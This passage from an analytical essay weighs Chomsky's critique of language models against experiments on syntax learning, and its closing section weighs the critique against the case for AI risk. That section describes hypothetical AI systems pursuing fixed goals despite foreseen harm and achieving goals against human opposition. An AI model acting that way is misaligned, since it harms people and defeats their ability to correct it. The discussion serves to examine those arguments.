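| Simple recurrent network, with or without attention | No clear preference |
| LSTM, with or without attention | The first verb (linear) |
| GRU (gated recurrent unit) without attention | The first verb (linear) |
| GRU with attention | The main verb (hierarchical) |

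Only three of the six recurrent network designs in this study learned the linear rule, though Futrell and Mahowald summarize the study as showing that recurrent networks learn it. All six chose the main verb more often when the language included subject-verb agreement, as in "the walrus does" and "the walruses do", which gave them another clue to the sentence's tree structure.

Even the GRU with attention got the whole question right only about 3 percent of the time, though it usually began with the right verb. From "his newt who can giggle could swim" it often produced "could his newt who giggle could swim", copying "could" to the front and deleting "can". Crain and Nakayama never observed a child making this mistake.

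Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found that the result depends heavily on what the network has to predict. They used a dataset of the same design from a follow-up study by McCoy and colleagues, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020). If the statement and its question together have $n$ words, the network's loss is

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{i=k}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

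McCoy and colleagues had set $k$ to the first word of the question, so their networks received no penalty for failing to predict the statement. A language model has $k=1$ and must predict every word of both. Transformers trained this way began the critical questions with the right verb 76 percent of the time, averaged over five runs, and some runs were perfect. In the main experiment, no transformer trained to predict only the question was perfect. When question-only training was repeated with a deeper, 12-layer network, three of five runs were perfect, but the average across all five was still only 60 percent. A GRU without attention also switched to the hierarchical rule when it had to predict everything.

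Ahuja and colleagues think this happens because trees make the whole text simpler to describe. They compared grammars using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{grammar}\mid\text{text})\propto P(\text{grammar})\times P(\text{text}\mid\text{grammar})$$

Simpler grammars get a higher prior probability. A grammar with trees can describe noun phrases once and reuse the description for subjects and objects, whereas a linear grammar has to repeat it. The linear rule is simpler if a learner only has to choose a verb, but less so if it has to predict the entire sentence. The researchers also found a dataset on which the linear grammar was more probable, and transformers trained on it failed to learn the hierarchical rule. This result makes their explanation much more convincing, because it could easily have failed that test.

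The experiment is good evidence against the last step of Chomsky's argument. A preference for simple descriptions, which isn't specific to language, was enough to favour the hierarchical rule. But the transformers learned from 100,000 tidy sentences generated by a tiny grammar, and they saw each sentence 24 times. Half of the examples paired a statement with its question, which is not how parents talk. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on about 10 million words from transcripts of real conversations with children, and those networks did not learn the hierarchical rule.

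### Gaps inside islands

Questions like "What did Anna fix?" are a harder case. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "fix" the gap. Each needs the other, so "What did Anna fix the bike?" is wrong. Some parts of a sentence, called islands, don't allow a gap inside them to connect to a filler outside. In "Anna thanked the man who fixed the bike", the clause "who fixed the bike" is an island, so "What did Anna thank the man who fixed?" is wrong. Nobody tells children that such questions are wrong, and the questions they do hear would also fit a grammar without islands.

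Learners may have indirect evidence, however. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* that islands restrict several constructions in the same way, including the one in "It was the bike that Anna fixed". A learner who noticed what these constructions share could use the common ones to learn about the rare ones.

Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy tested language models on such sentences in *Using computational models to test syntactic learnability* (2024). After a filler, the models predicted a gap, but much less strongly inside an island. The researchers concluded that people need not be born with these constraints because they can learn them.

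Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir replied in the same year with two exceptions to the constraints:

| Construction | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gap | Which report did Anna file without reading? | Which report did Anna file the letter without reading? |
| Across-the-board movement | Which book did Anna buy and Tom read? | Which book did Anna buy and Tom read the paper? |

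In the first row, the gap after "reading" is inside an island, but English allows it if there is another gap after "file". In the second, both halves of the sentence need a gap. A model that has only learned to avoid gaps in certain places will get these wrong. Networks trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children scored barely above chance. When Lan and colleagues added examples of the two constructions to the training text, one of the networks improved considerably. The researchers took this as support for Chomsky, because it suggested that the original text had too few examples.

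The amount of language a child hears did contain too few examples for the networks tested, but children might be better general-purpose learners. No number of such failures can therefore establish that a learner needs inborn grammar. But if even one network learned the constraints and their exceptions from that much language, without a bias specific to language, it would show that such a bias is unnecessary.

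### Networks on a child's ration

Yang and colleagues looked for such a success by training transformers on 10 to 100 million words, mostly transcribed speech at the smaller sizes. They tested the models on questions, islands, reflexives and "wanna". In the reflexive test, "The boy said the girl likes herself" is right and "himself" is wrong. "Wanna" can replace "want to" in "When do you want to laugh?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?" For the sets of 10 and 50 million words, they removed the sentences that provide direct evidence for the right rule.

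| Test | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 38% | 80% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 55.3% | 92.5% |
| Reflexives | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 57.5% | 89.4% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | not reported | not reported |

The children's figures for islands cover only one type. A network that guessed would score 50 percent. The children had to produce sentences or act them out, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the networks', but the children improved sharply within a year or two. The networks made no progress on questions.

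Yang and colleagues stress that the transformers beat chance on all four tests after only 10 million words. But an n-gram model with four words of memory, trained on the same 10 million words, also beat chance on three of them, scoring 60.7 percent on questions, 77.4 percent on "wanna" and 58.3 percent on islands. The n-gram model can't represent a syntactic tree, yet it did about as well as the transformers or better on questions and "wanna", so the transformers' scores on those two tests aren't evidence that they learned the grammar. Their scores on islands are better evidence, because they beat the n-gram model by about ten points.

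The gap is smaller on ordinary grammar. Since 2023, the annual BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train the best model they can on 10 or 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model in their review, GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent on BLiMP's sentence pairs after 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent. GPT-BERT won the 2024 contest. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT's average on language tasks. Some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

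These scores slightly overstate how well the networks compare with children, because the third contest allowed ten passes through the text. A model in the larger track could therefore process a billion words in total, while a child hears each conversation once.

The organisers also let researchers add pictures, or feedback from a larger model acting as a teacher. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry with pictures beat the organisers' baselines and no entry with a teacher beat the best text-only models. These results count against the idea that networks lack only visual input or interaction, although the way the organisers supplied the pictures may have weakened the entries that used them.

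### Giving a network a head start

If children have a helpful bias, researchers could try giving it to a network. In 2025 Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths trained a network on many small artificial languages before training it on any English, which gave it a bias towards the kinds of pattern those languages contained. It could then learn new artificial patterns from few examples, and learned some English syntax from ordinary sentences. Jeffrey Bowers objected in a comment that the method doesn't make language models much more data-efficient, and Bowers and Mitchell repeat this criticism.

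Yang and colleagues had similar trouble with three other biases, none of which helped consistently across the four constructions. They trained networks on nested brackets before English, steered the networks' attention along syntactic trees, or limited their memory early in training to resemble a young child's. Steering attention along trees helped most on general tests of grammar. It also helped with questions and reflexives, but not with islands.

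Bowers and Mitchell conclude that networks lack the innate biases that people have for learning language. The gap shows that children either start with better biases or get more out of what they hear, but not that their advantage is specific to grammar. Hartmut Fitz and Franklin Chang argued in 2017, for example, that children get the structure of questions from the structure of the meaning they want to express. A child who wants to know whether the tall man is happy already connects "is" with "happy", and needs no separate rule against moving the other "is". Bazin and colleagues rightly conclude from the contests that small models have neither refuted Chomsky's argument nor shown that universal grammar is necessary.

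The gap also doesn't limit what a network can learn from more text. Chomsky's argument depends on evidence being scarce, but a large model has plenty. A trillion words makes about 50 billion sentences of 20 words each. If only one in 10,000 of them distinguished the two rules for questions, the model would still see five million examples. When Yang and colleagues gave their test to GPT-5.4, it scored over 90 percent on every part, including the questions on which their small transformers had done little better than chance.

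A learner that needs thousands of times more data than a child can still reach the same result if it gets that data. Its inefficiency matters for most of the world's languages, which have little written text, but not for learning English grammar.

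## What the critique predicted about capability, and what happened

Chomsky and his co-authors made several forecasts about machines, although a theory of how children learn from a few million words doesn't predict what a machine can do after training on a trillion. By late 2026, there was enough evidence to judge most of the forecasts.

A fair assessment of the critique separates its forecasts about machines' behaviour from its claims about human science. Good performance by a machine can refute the forecasts but not the claims about science, because a machine that nobody understands adds nothing to what people can explain.

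| Statement | What it is about | Score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013: we are "eons away" from a theory of being smart | Human science | Still standing |
| 2023: the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious" | Behaviour | Wrong |
| 2023: such programs "may well" misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | Behaviour | Wrong, on the little evidence there is |
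| 2023: they cannot explain the rules of English syntax | Behaviour | Mostly right when published, wrong by late 2024 |
| 2023: prediction without explanation is "pseudoscience", even when it succeeds | Human science | Not a forecast |
| 2023: developers "will continue to struggle" to make chatbots both creative and inoffensive | Developers | Too vague to fail |
| 2025: more computing power alone won't readily give models a human-like command of sentence structure | Behaviour | Open |

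### A theory of being smart

The remark about eons comes from a podcast interview, Danaylov's *Noam Chomsky on AI* (2013). Chomsky said that a program is a theory written in an obscure notation so that a machine can run it. He said people should therefore ask whether it gives insight, as they would of any theory, and he thought the existing programs gave none. He asked whether anyone could design "a theory of being smart", and answered, "We're eons away from doing that."

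Chomsky was talking here about what people can explain, although out of context the remark sounds like a forecast that intelligent machines were eons away. The interview's headline encourages that reading because it calls the singularity (a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves far beyond human abilities) science fiction. In the same interview he dismissed Deep Blue and Watson as little more than publicity, although Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion and Watson had beaten the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Their victories weren't in doubt, so he was evidently judging them by what they taught people about thinking.

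The remark has held up, since nobody has a theory of being smart and researchers who look inside language models have explained only small pieces of what the models do. Piantadosi might reply that a trained network is already such a theory, because Chomsky counts programs as theories. But Chomsky's test was whether the theory gives insight, and a network that nobody can interpret doesn't pass it.

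### What the essay put at stake

In 2012 Chomsky conceded that a computer trained on enough film would predict the view from a window better than physicists could. He and his colleagues made a much bolder claim in their 2023 essay, that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious." That claim has no hedge or time limit, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. They were more careful about the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to," writing only that a program "may well" get it wrong.

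If "superficial and dubious" means scientifically worthless, the sentence doesn't predict how the systems will behave and can't support the claim about their limits. This charitable reading has some basis, because Chomsky and his co-authors mention enthusiasts whose programs correctly predict how physical bodies move and call this pseudoscience "even when successful". Journalists took the sentence as a forecast. Fortune reported that, according to Chomsky, the technology might never be capable of the original and thoughtful discussions that human brains excel at.

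### The trophy and the suitcase

Computer scientists had by then spent a decade on a test that statistical methods seemed unlikely to pass. The AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 and published it the next year. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque named such pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains one about city councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence.

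Levesque wanted to rule out shortcuts. A program is given only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as always picking the nearest noun is right only half the time. He also excluded pairs that a program could solve by counting which words occur together. For example, "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is unsuitable because "racecar" and "fast" often appear in the same texts. The remaining pairs seemed to require common sense about sizes, containers and motives.

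At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In 2018, programs based on BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer. Kocijan's team reached 72.5 percent in May 2019 on a standard set of 273 sentences, and another team reached 90.1 percent by November. The successful programs were transformers trained on large amounts of text and then on similar problems.

Chomsky made no forecast about this test, so the result doesn't count against him directly. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Marcus and some of the test's creators, conclude that solving the schemas doesn't show common sense, let alone intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in an email in February 2011 that people would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" to solve the challenge without solving the problem of understanding. That April, another researcher, Ed Hovy,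 said that a smart graduate student could probably crack it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first program that did much better than chance.

The sceptics who forecast best expected machines to pass tests and denied in advance that passing would prove much. Their position is reasonable, but nobody can test it unless the sceptics also name an achievement that would count. In 2013, Charles Ortiz and several others suggested making programs explain their answers.

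### John's stubbornness, the same morning

"John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" means that John won't talk to Bill. Without "Bill", the sentence means that other people can't usefully talk to John. Chomsky and his co-authors expected a program to miss this change because it would reason by analogy. Since "John ate" means that John ate something, the program would take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to someone.

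But English also contains better analogies. In "The coffee is too hot to drink" and "The box is too heavy to lift", the subject is the thing people would drink or lift. A program trained on such sentences need not follow the worse analogy. If it did, it would predict the next text badly whenever that text depended on the meaning, and training would penalize the error.

The essay appeared on March 8, 2023. At 4:34 that morning, a user of the discussion site MetaFilter posted ChatGPT's interpretation of the sentence in a thread called *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). The interpretation was correct: John is unwilling to listen to others, and his stubbornness makes it difficult or impossible to communicate with him.

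A single answer is weak evidence. Chomsky had used the sentence in print since the 1980s, so ChatGPT could have learned an explanation of it from its training text. Still, the authors chose this sentence, and anyone could have checked it in a minute.

The same thread shows how unreliable such anecdotes can be. Another user complained of spending half an hour or more trying to correct ChatGPT about learning curves. It kept apologizing and then repeating that a steep learning curve means something is difficult to learn, which the user called entirely backward. A third user pointed out that most English speakers use the phrase as ChatGPT did.

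### Eliza's cast

*Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023, later revised to include newer systems) was a much better test of the claim that the programs can't explain the rules of English syntax. The researchers gave four models the kind of exercise that students do in a linguistics course. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

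One exercise used the sentence "Eliza wanted her cast out," which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted some woman expelled. All four models recognized that the sentence is ambiguous, but only o1 drew two syntactic trees that showed why. The researchers wrote new sentences for the study so that the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Three graduate students in linguistics graded each answer, and the majority decided. The table gives the number of correct trees out of 30, calculated from the published proportions.

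| Trees for | o1 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sentences | 19 | 10 or fewer |
| Sentences with phrases nested in phrases of the same type | 26 | about 11 |
| Sentences with a word away from where it is understood | 28 | 6 to 8 |

The sentences in the last row included close relatives of the one about John, of the type "John is tough to please".

Another sentence was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", which has one clause inside another in the middle of a third. People hardly ever write such sentences, so a model has few to copy. When the researchers asked for another layer, o1 produced "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented". This is grammatical, though nearly unreadable, and the prose is now by a philosopher whom Nietzsche admired, not by Nietzsche himself.

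To avoid English altogether, the researchers invented 30 small languages of 40 words each and asked the models for the sound rule behind each one. In one language, words such as "affo" and "amessi" showed that sounds like *f* and *s* become long between vowels. o1 stated this rule correctly. GPT-4 noticed the lengthening but said it happened before unstressed vowels, although the data contained no information about stress. Only o1 worked out where the rule applies in most of the languages.

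The essay's claim was fair at the time, because ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and even a later version of GPT-3.5 failed most of the tree-drawing exercises. The o1 results that refuted it came from a September 2024 version, released 18 months after the essay. Pohl, writing for the University of California, quotes Beguš as concluding that the most advanced models "can reflect on how language is organized". In 2025 a contributor to Language Log asked GPT-5 for a tree of "They cancelled the ceremony to honor Tom Hanks", and its answer included an unprompted note that the sentence is ambiguous. A human reader had just misread the original newspaper headline to mean that the cancellation was intended to honour Hanks.

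In these exercises, a model has to apply analyses that linguists have already worked out. Explaining why English has these rules and not others is much harder. Beguš and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether a model can propose an analysis that no human has.

A model may also be able to recite an explanation without being able to apply it. In early 2023 ChatGPT could explain why "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless. But when Piantadosi asked for more sentences like it, the results included "Blue glittery unicorns jump excitedly". Kodner and colleagues object that a unicorn could be both blue and glittery, and that all of ChatGPT's examples copied the template of Chomsky's sentence. With the sentence about John, the reverse happened: ChatGPT understood it at a time when it was bad at syntactic analysis. A model can therefore have either ability without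 the other, which undermines the essay's inference that a model that fails to explain syntax will also fail to interpret sentences.

### Glarts, salmon and a missing verb

In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (2025), Murphy, Leivada and colleagues reached much more negative conclusions than Beguš did. They gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released after o1, and repeated each prompt three times.

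Their best evidence is the model's failure at a task that people find easy. They asked for an unmistakably ungrammatical sentence, which a person could produce by listing words at random, and the model gave them a surreal but grammatical one. The model also did badly at judging degrees of acceptability. Of ten sentences that linguists regard as partly acceptable, it put only one in that category. It reported no problem with "The salmon was fast and delicious", which sounds odd because "fast" describes a live fish and "delicious" describes a meal.

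People make several of the other errors too. The model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", but linguists study such sentences because they sound fine until someone tries to work out what they mean. It also accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which is missing a verb, an error English speakers often miss. Some of the marking is also debatable. The model lost a point for rejecting "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which Murphy and colleagues count as grammatical because Saul could be the name of a pet or robot that Jimmy might win. They acknowledge that they had no human scores for comparison, so the study can't show that the model did worse than people would.

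Futrell and Mahowald's retest with Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't settle the matter either, because the string in the published prompt, "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts", has six words and the one they quote has five. They also say they don't generally endorse judging models by one-off prompts, which is a good reason not to rely on either result.

Murphy and colleagues also predicted that more computing power wouldn't readily solve the problem of combining words into structured meanings, where they wrote that deep learning is hitting a wall. A few dozen prompts to one small model are a weak basis for that prediction. GPT-5.4 scored high on Yang and colleagues' test of questions, islands and similar constructions, which shows that larger systems could handle at least some of the grammar. But that test doesn't cover everything Murphy and colleagues had in mind.

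A larger study makes a better case for the critics. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports results on 9,720 test items about sentences with clauses nested in the middle. Some describe plausible events and others implausible ones, such as doctors delivering mail. As the nesting deepened, models became less accurate and relied more on plausibility and less on structure. The accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences reached 25 percentage points or more. Reasoning models were more accurate, but they still sometimes refused to give an answer because it was implausible. People also guess from plausibility when a sentence gets too tangled, so the mistake isn't necessarily unique to models. But it means a model can seem to follow a complicated sentence when it is guessing from what usually happens.

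### What a proof explains

The forecast of "superficial and dubious" predictions covers far more than grammar, and mathematics provides a clear counterexample. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and scored high enough for a gold medal.

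Chomsky and colleagues wrote that the programs' deepest flaw is the inability to say "what is not the case and what could and could not be the case", which is how their essay defines explanation. A proof does this, since it shows that a statement could not have been false. So a system that can prove statements it hasn't met before has, by that definition, at least part of the ability to explain that they thought it must lack.

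Some of Chomsky's concern still applies to AI proofs. A computer can verify every line of a proof without anyone understanding the idea behind it, and mathematicians value proofs that show why a result is true. His 2013 question, whether a program gives people insight, has to be answered separately for each AI proof. A theorem also isn't a causal explanation like the essay's example of gravity and the apple. But these points concern what people gain from a machine's work, while the essay's forecast was about how good the work would be.

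### From different to incapable

The authors argued that the programs work differently from people, and their forecasts went wrong when they concluded from this that the programs can't do some of the things people do. That follows only if the human way of doing those things is the only way. Deep Blue was already a counterexample in chess. It won by searching around 200 million positions a second, which no human player does.

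Chomsky's 1957 argument had no such gap. He showed that a chain with too short a memory must make the same prediction after "I" and after "She", and that limit follows from what the chain can compute, regardless of how human minds work. To establish a similar limit for ChatGPT, the authors would have needed a proof about transformers. Instead, they listed ways ChatGPT differs from a child, such as how much data it needs and which languages it can learn.

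Differences in mechanism are still good evidence about how a system will fail. Someone who knows that aeroplanes don't flap their wings can predict that most will need a runway, but can't conclude that they won't fly. Similarly, a critic who knew that language models learn from what people usually write could have predicted that they would make mistakes with unusual sentences, such as one about doctors delivering mail.

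### The argument from scale

Three years before the essay, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had made a very different forecast based on the same technology. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argued that simple networks would keep getting more intelligent as developers made them larger and gave them more data and computing power. Branwen was responding to GPT-3, which had almost the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in total.

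Part of the argument was a measured trend. Researchers at OpenAI had found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, provided that it has enough data and training:

$$\text{loss}\propto N^{-0.076}$$

For a model 117 times as large, this gives $117^{-0.076}\approx0.70$, or a loss about 30 percent lower. GPT-3 fitted the trend, and Gwern saw no sign that the curve was about to flatten.

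A lower loss doesn't guarantee new abilities, so Gwern also had to explain why better prediction should lead to them. Gwern's explanation was that networks take shortcuts for as long as shortcuts work. A network can memorize the sums of all pairs of numbers below 100, because there are only 10,000 pairs. For numbers below a million there are a trillion pairs, almost six times as many as GPT-3 had parameters. With enough varied examples, the easiest way to predict sums is to learn to add. Gwern thought the same would happen with other skills, including picking up a new task from a few examples. GPT-3 already showed that skill, which nobody had built in.

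This reasoning has held up far better than the essay's. Gwern started from measurements, gave a mechanism, and anticipated general systems with abilities their developers hadn't programmed. But Gwern had wrongly expected returns to start diminishing before models reached GPT-3's size, and admitted to being surprised. Gwern also thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their research plans because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", but companies soon began one.

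The argument was vague about timing as well. A smooth loss curve doesn't show which ability will appear at which size, and Gwern asked how anyone could predict that but offered no answer. He closed the essay's summary by asking whether the 2020s would bring a plateau or a singularity.

In 2011 Norvig defended probabilistic models as a way of doing science. He didn't predict that people would soon be holding conversations with one, so he deserves no credit for forecasting that capability.

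### What text prediction can take credit for

Critics can reply that the systems of 2026 aren't the ones they criticized. Piantadosi called language models philosophically important because they succeed through training on text prediction alone. Current systems also go through extensive reinforcement learning, and they reason at length before answering, run programs and search for information. If they needed all this to succeed, their success doesn't show that text prediction alone is enough.

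This is the critics' best reply, and Beguš's results support it. GPT-4 and o1 both learned from enormous amounts of text, but GPT-4 drew 6 of the 30 trees in the last row of the table correctly and o1 drew 28. Beguš and colleagues suspect that o1's chain of reasoning made the difference. Marcus, who has long argued that networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols, can also point out that software made of such rules checks the proofs of some AI systems for mathematics. Someone who had said in 2023 only that next-word prediction wouldn't be enough for expert work would have a good case.

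However, the essay forecast that the predictions of "machine learning systems" in general would be superficial, and that includes systems trained by reinforcement learning. Developers also succeeded without giving the models a universal grammar or restricting which languages they could learn, which the essay treated as essential.

The additions also depend on text prediction. Reinforcement learning works only if some attempts succeed. A network that started from random numbers would almost never write a correct proof, but one trained on a great deal of mathematics sometimes will. In 2020 Gwern described text prediction as "not the whole picture, but a big part", and that still seems about right.

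### Confident falsehoods

The critics' complaint that chatbots state falsehoods as readily as truths was better supported. Fortune noted in March 2023 that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all given people inaccurate information.

The cause is the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose that nine out of ten texts that mention some myth repeat it and the tenth corrects it. The model gets the lowest loss by giving the myth a probability of 0.9. Even if the model has learned that the myth is false, next-word training alone does not reward it for saying so more often than the texts do. Later training can reward true answers, but only where a person or program can tell which answers are true.

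Training models to reason didn't remove the problem. When Murphy and colleagues asked o3-mini-high to draw a tree for the sentence about the doctor, the nurse and the hospital, it added a second "met" and analysed the result as if it were the original sentence. A linguist would spot this at once, but a student using the model to learn syntax might not. Such an error does little harm in a computer-checked proof, because the software will reject it. But in legal or medical advice, checking every statement can take an expert longer than writing the advice would have.

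## What the critique implied about AI risk

The case for AI risk is about systems that could harm everyone. Around the summer of 2016, an interviewer asked Chomsky whether the singularity was one of the main threats to human survival, along with climate change and nuclear war. "I've been listening to this for 60 years," he replied. According to Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover*, he said that people had always promised computers that would do one thing or another within six months, and that those computers still hadn't arrived. He also thought nobody had any idea how to make a machine do anything like the creative things every four-year-old does.

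In his answer, he denies only that AI will become capable enough to overpower people. He doesn't address the other two premises of the argument for AI risk, which concern the systems' aims and people's ability to correct them in time.

### Sixty years of false alarms

A record of failed promises is some evidence against the next promise, but less than it seems. Laplace had a rule for events that have never happened, based on the same idea as his smoothing method for unseen words. If something has failed to happen in each of $n$ years, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen within the next $m$ years is

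$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success in the next ten years after 60 years of failure is 10/71, or about 14 percent. The rule is crude because it ignores everything people know about how the technology is progressing. But even taken alone, the 60 years of failure Chomsky cited were no reason to leave AI off a list of threats, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

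His other reason assumes that people must know how to produce an ability before they can build a machine that has it. He described a chess program as the result of a hundred grandmasters spending years working out what to do in all sorts of positions, which lets it beat a grandmaster who has half an hour to think. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess far better than any person by playing against itself, without advice from grandmasters. Natural selection also produced the minds of four-year-olds without relying on a theory of how they think. Not knowing how to design an ability is therefore weak evidence that training won't produce it.

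Showing that such machines were a long way off would not have been enough either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Norvig's co-author on a standard AI textbook, made this point in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution, because the right time to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the danger arrives.

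Chomsky expected machines to take over some skilled work. In June 2016, AlterNet reported his view that programmers might one day capture whatever a trained radiologist does with an X-ray. He approved of this if it freed people for more creative work, but not if companies used it to maximize profit and "throw people into the trash can". He worried about the people who would control the machines. AlterNet's *We’re approaching the most dangerous point in human history* reported his April 2022 warning, in which the threats were nuclear war and climate change.

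The 2023 essay was also about capability. It said that some people saw chatbots as the first glimmers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people in every area, and replied, "That day may come, but its dawn is not yet breaking." Futurism headlined Noor Al-Sibai's report on the essay "Noam Chomsky: AI Isn't Coming For Us All, You Idiots". The line the report quoted says that AGI hasn't arrived, and the headline turned this into reassurance about danger.

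### If the critics are right

The three claims that people group under the linguistic critique have quite different consequences for the risk case.

| Claim | Consequence for the risk case if it is true |
|---|---|
| Language models don't explain human language | None for how capable they become or what they aim at. If nobody can explain the models either, they are harder to control. |
| They don't understand what they write | Depends on whether dangerous actions need the kind of understanding they lack |
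| Their abilities are therefore limited | The premise about capability fails for these models, provided the limits are low enough |

In a debate about larger language models, Pinker and Aaronson separated two of these issues. One is whether people think and speak the way the models do, and the other is whether enlarging the models is the way to build better AI. Only the answer to the second affects how dangerous the models could become.

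Chomsky complained that statistical language models give people no insight (first row of the table). If he was right, their developers will find it hard to tell what a system is aiming at, or what it will do in a situation they haven't tested. Someone who accepted this part of the critique and saw that the models were becoming more capable had a reason to be more worried rather than reassured.

### Knowing about harm and minding it

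The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a program couldn't be smart enough to find ways to subvert human society, in pursuit of goals people had set for it, "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for those people.

Russell replies that the program might know perfectly well what it was doing to people and carry on, because nothing in its goal gives it a reason to stop. His real-world case is social media, where he says algorithms learned to get more clicks by manipulating what people want. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

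| Plan | Clicks | Harm the program predicts | Clicks minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show people varied news | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Make people angry | 110 | 50 | 60 |

A program that maximizes clicks will make people angry, even though it accurately predicts the harm. Better understanding would improve its predictions of harm, but the program doesn't use those predictions to choose what to do.

Russell wins this exchange partly by definition, as he more or less admits, because he assumes that the program pursues a fixed goal that omits something people care about. A language model has learned from a great deal of text about what people care about, and developers can try to train it to take harm into account. If the training works, the model's knowledge of harm does affect its choices. Whether it will work is a question about aims, and neither Brooks nor Chomsky's theory of language answers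 it.

Some harm requires no understanding. Influenza viruses, for example, kill hundreds of thousands of people in a typical year. But a virus can't notice that doctors are about to stop it and plan around them. The argument for AI risk concerns systems that can achieve their goals despite human opposition, and such systems would need at least some of the abilities that people call understanding.

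The risks from AI depend least on grounding. A system that had learned only from text, and couldn't tell left from right, could still break into a computer network, because nearly everything it would have to read or write is text. Competent use of language matters more, since a system that misread ordinary requests would persuade few people of anything.

A planner also has to work out what would happen after each action it could take. The 2023 essay said that machine learning programs can't reason about causes in this way. If that had been true, they would have planned poorly in unfamiliar situations, and the critique would have been a strong argument against the risk case. The essay's bearing on risk therefore depends on its forecasts about behaviour, which have mostly failed.

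A system with a badly flawed understanding of the world could also still be dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a detailed case for AI risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that starts out certain that the universe is finite. No astronomical evidence could change that belief, and the AI might make foolish decisions as a result. But Bostrom saw no obvious reason why a system with such a flaw couldn't be effective enough in other areas to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

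Poor understanding can prevent some catastrophes, but it can also cause others. Someone who asks a robot to fetch coffee as fast as possible doesn't want it to knock over a child on the way. A robot that understands this and acts on it is safer than one that takes the words literally.

### Following orders

Chomsky and his co-authors came closest to the risk case when they compared ChatGPT's moral indifference to "just following orders". This indifference is a fairly mild problem in a chatbot that only answers questions about Mars, but it would be the danger the risk case describes in a system that could act in the world and carry out long plans. The essay also claims that developers can't give such programs moral principles and can only restrict what they say, which is if anything more pessimistic than the second premise requires.

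The two arguments differ on how morality relates to intelligence. The essay treats moral thinking as part of true intelligence. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Russell illustrates the thesis by noting that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

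If Chomsky and his colleagues insisted that a system without morals isn't truly intelligent, whatever it can do, the word "intelligent" would no longer help us predict what a system can do. People would still need protection from a capable system with no morals, whether or not they called it intelligent.

Pinker, who had asked Chomsky the question at MIT in 2011, also doubts the case for AI risk, but for reasons unrelated to grammar. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him asking why even superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters or take over the world. He says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", which is almost exactly Bostrom's thesis. Pinker concludes from this that intelligent machines need not want power.

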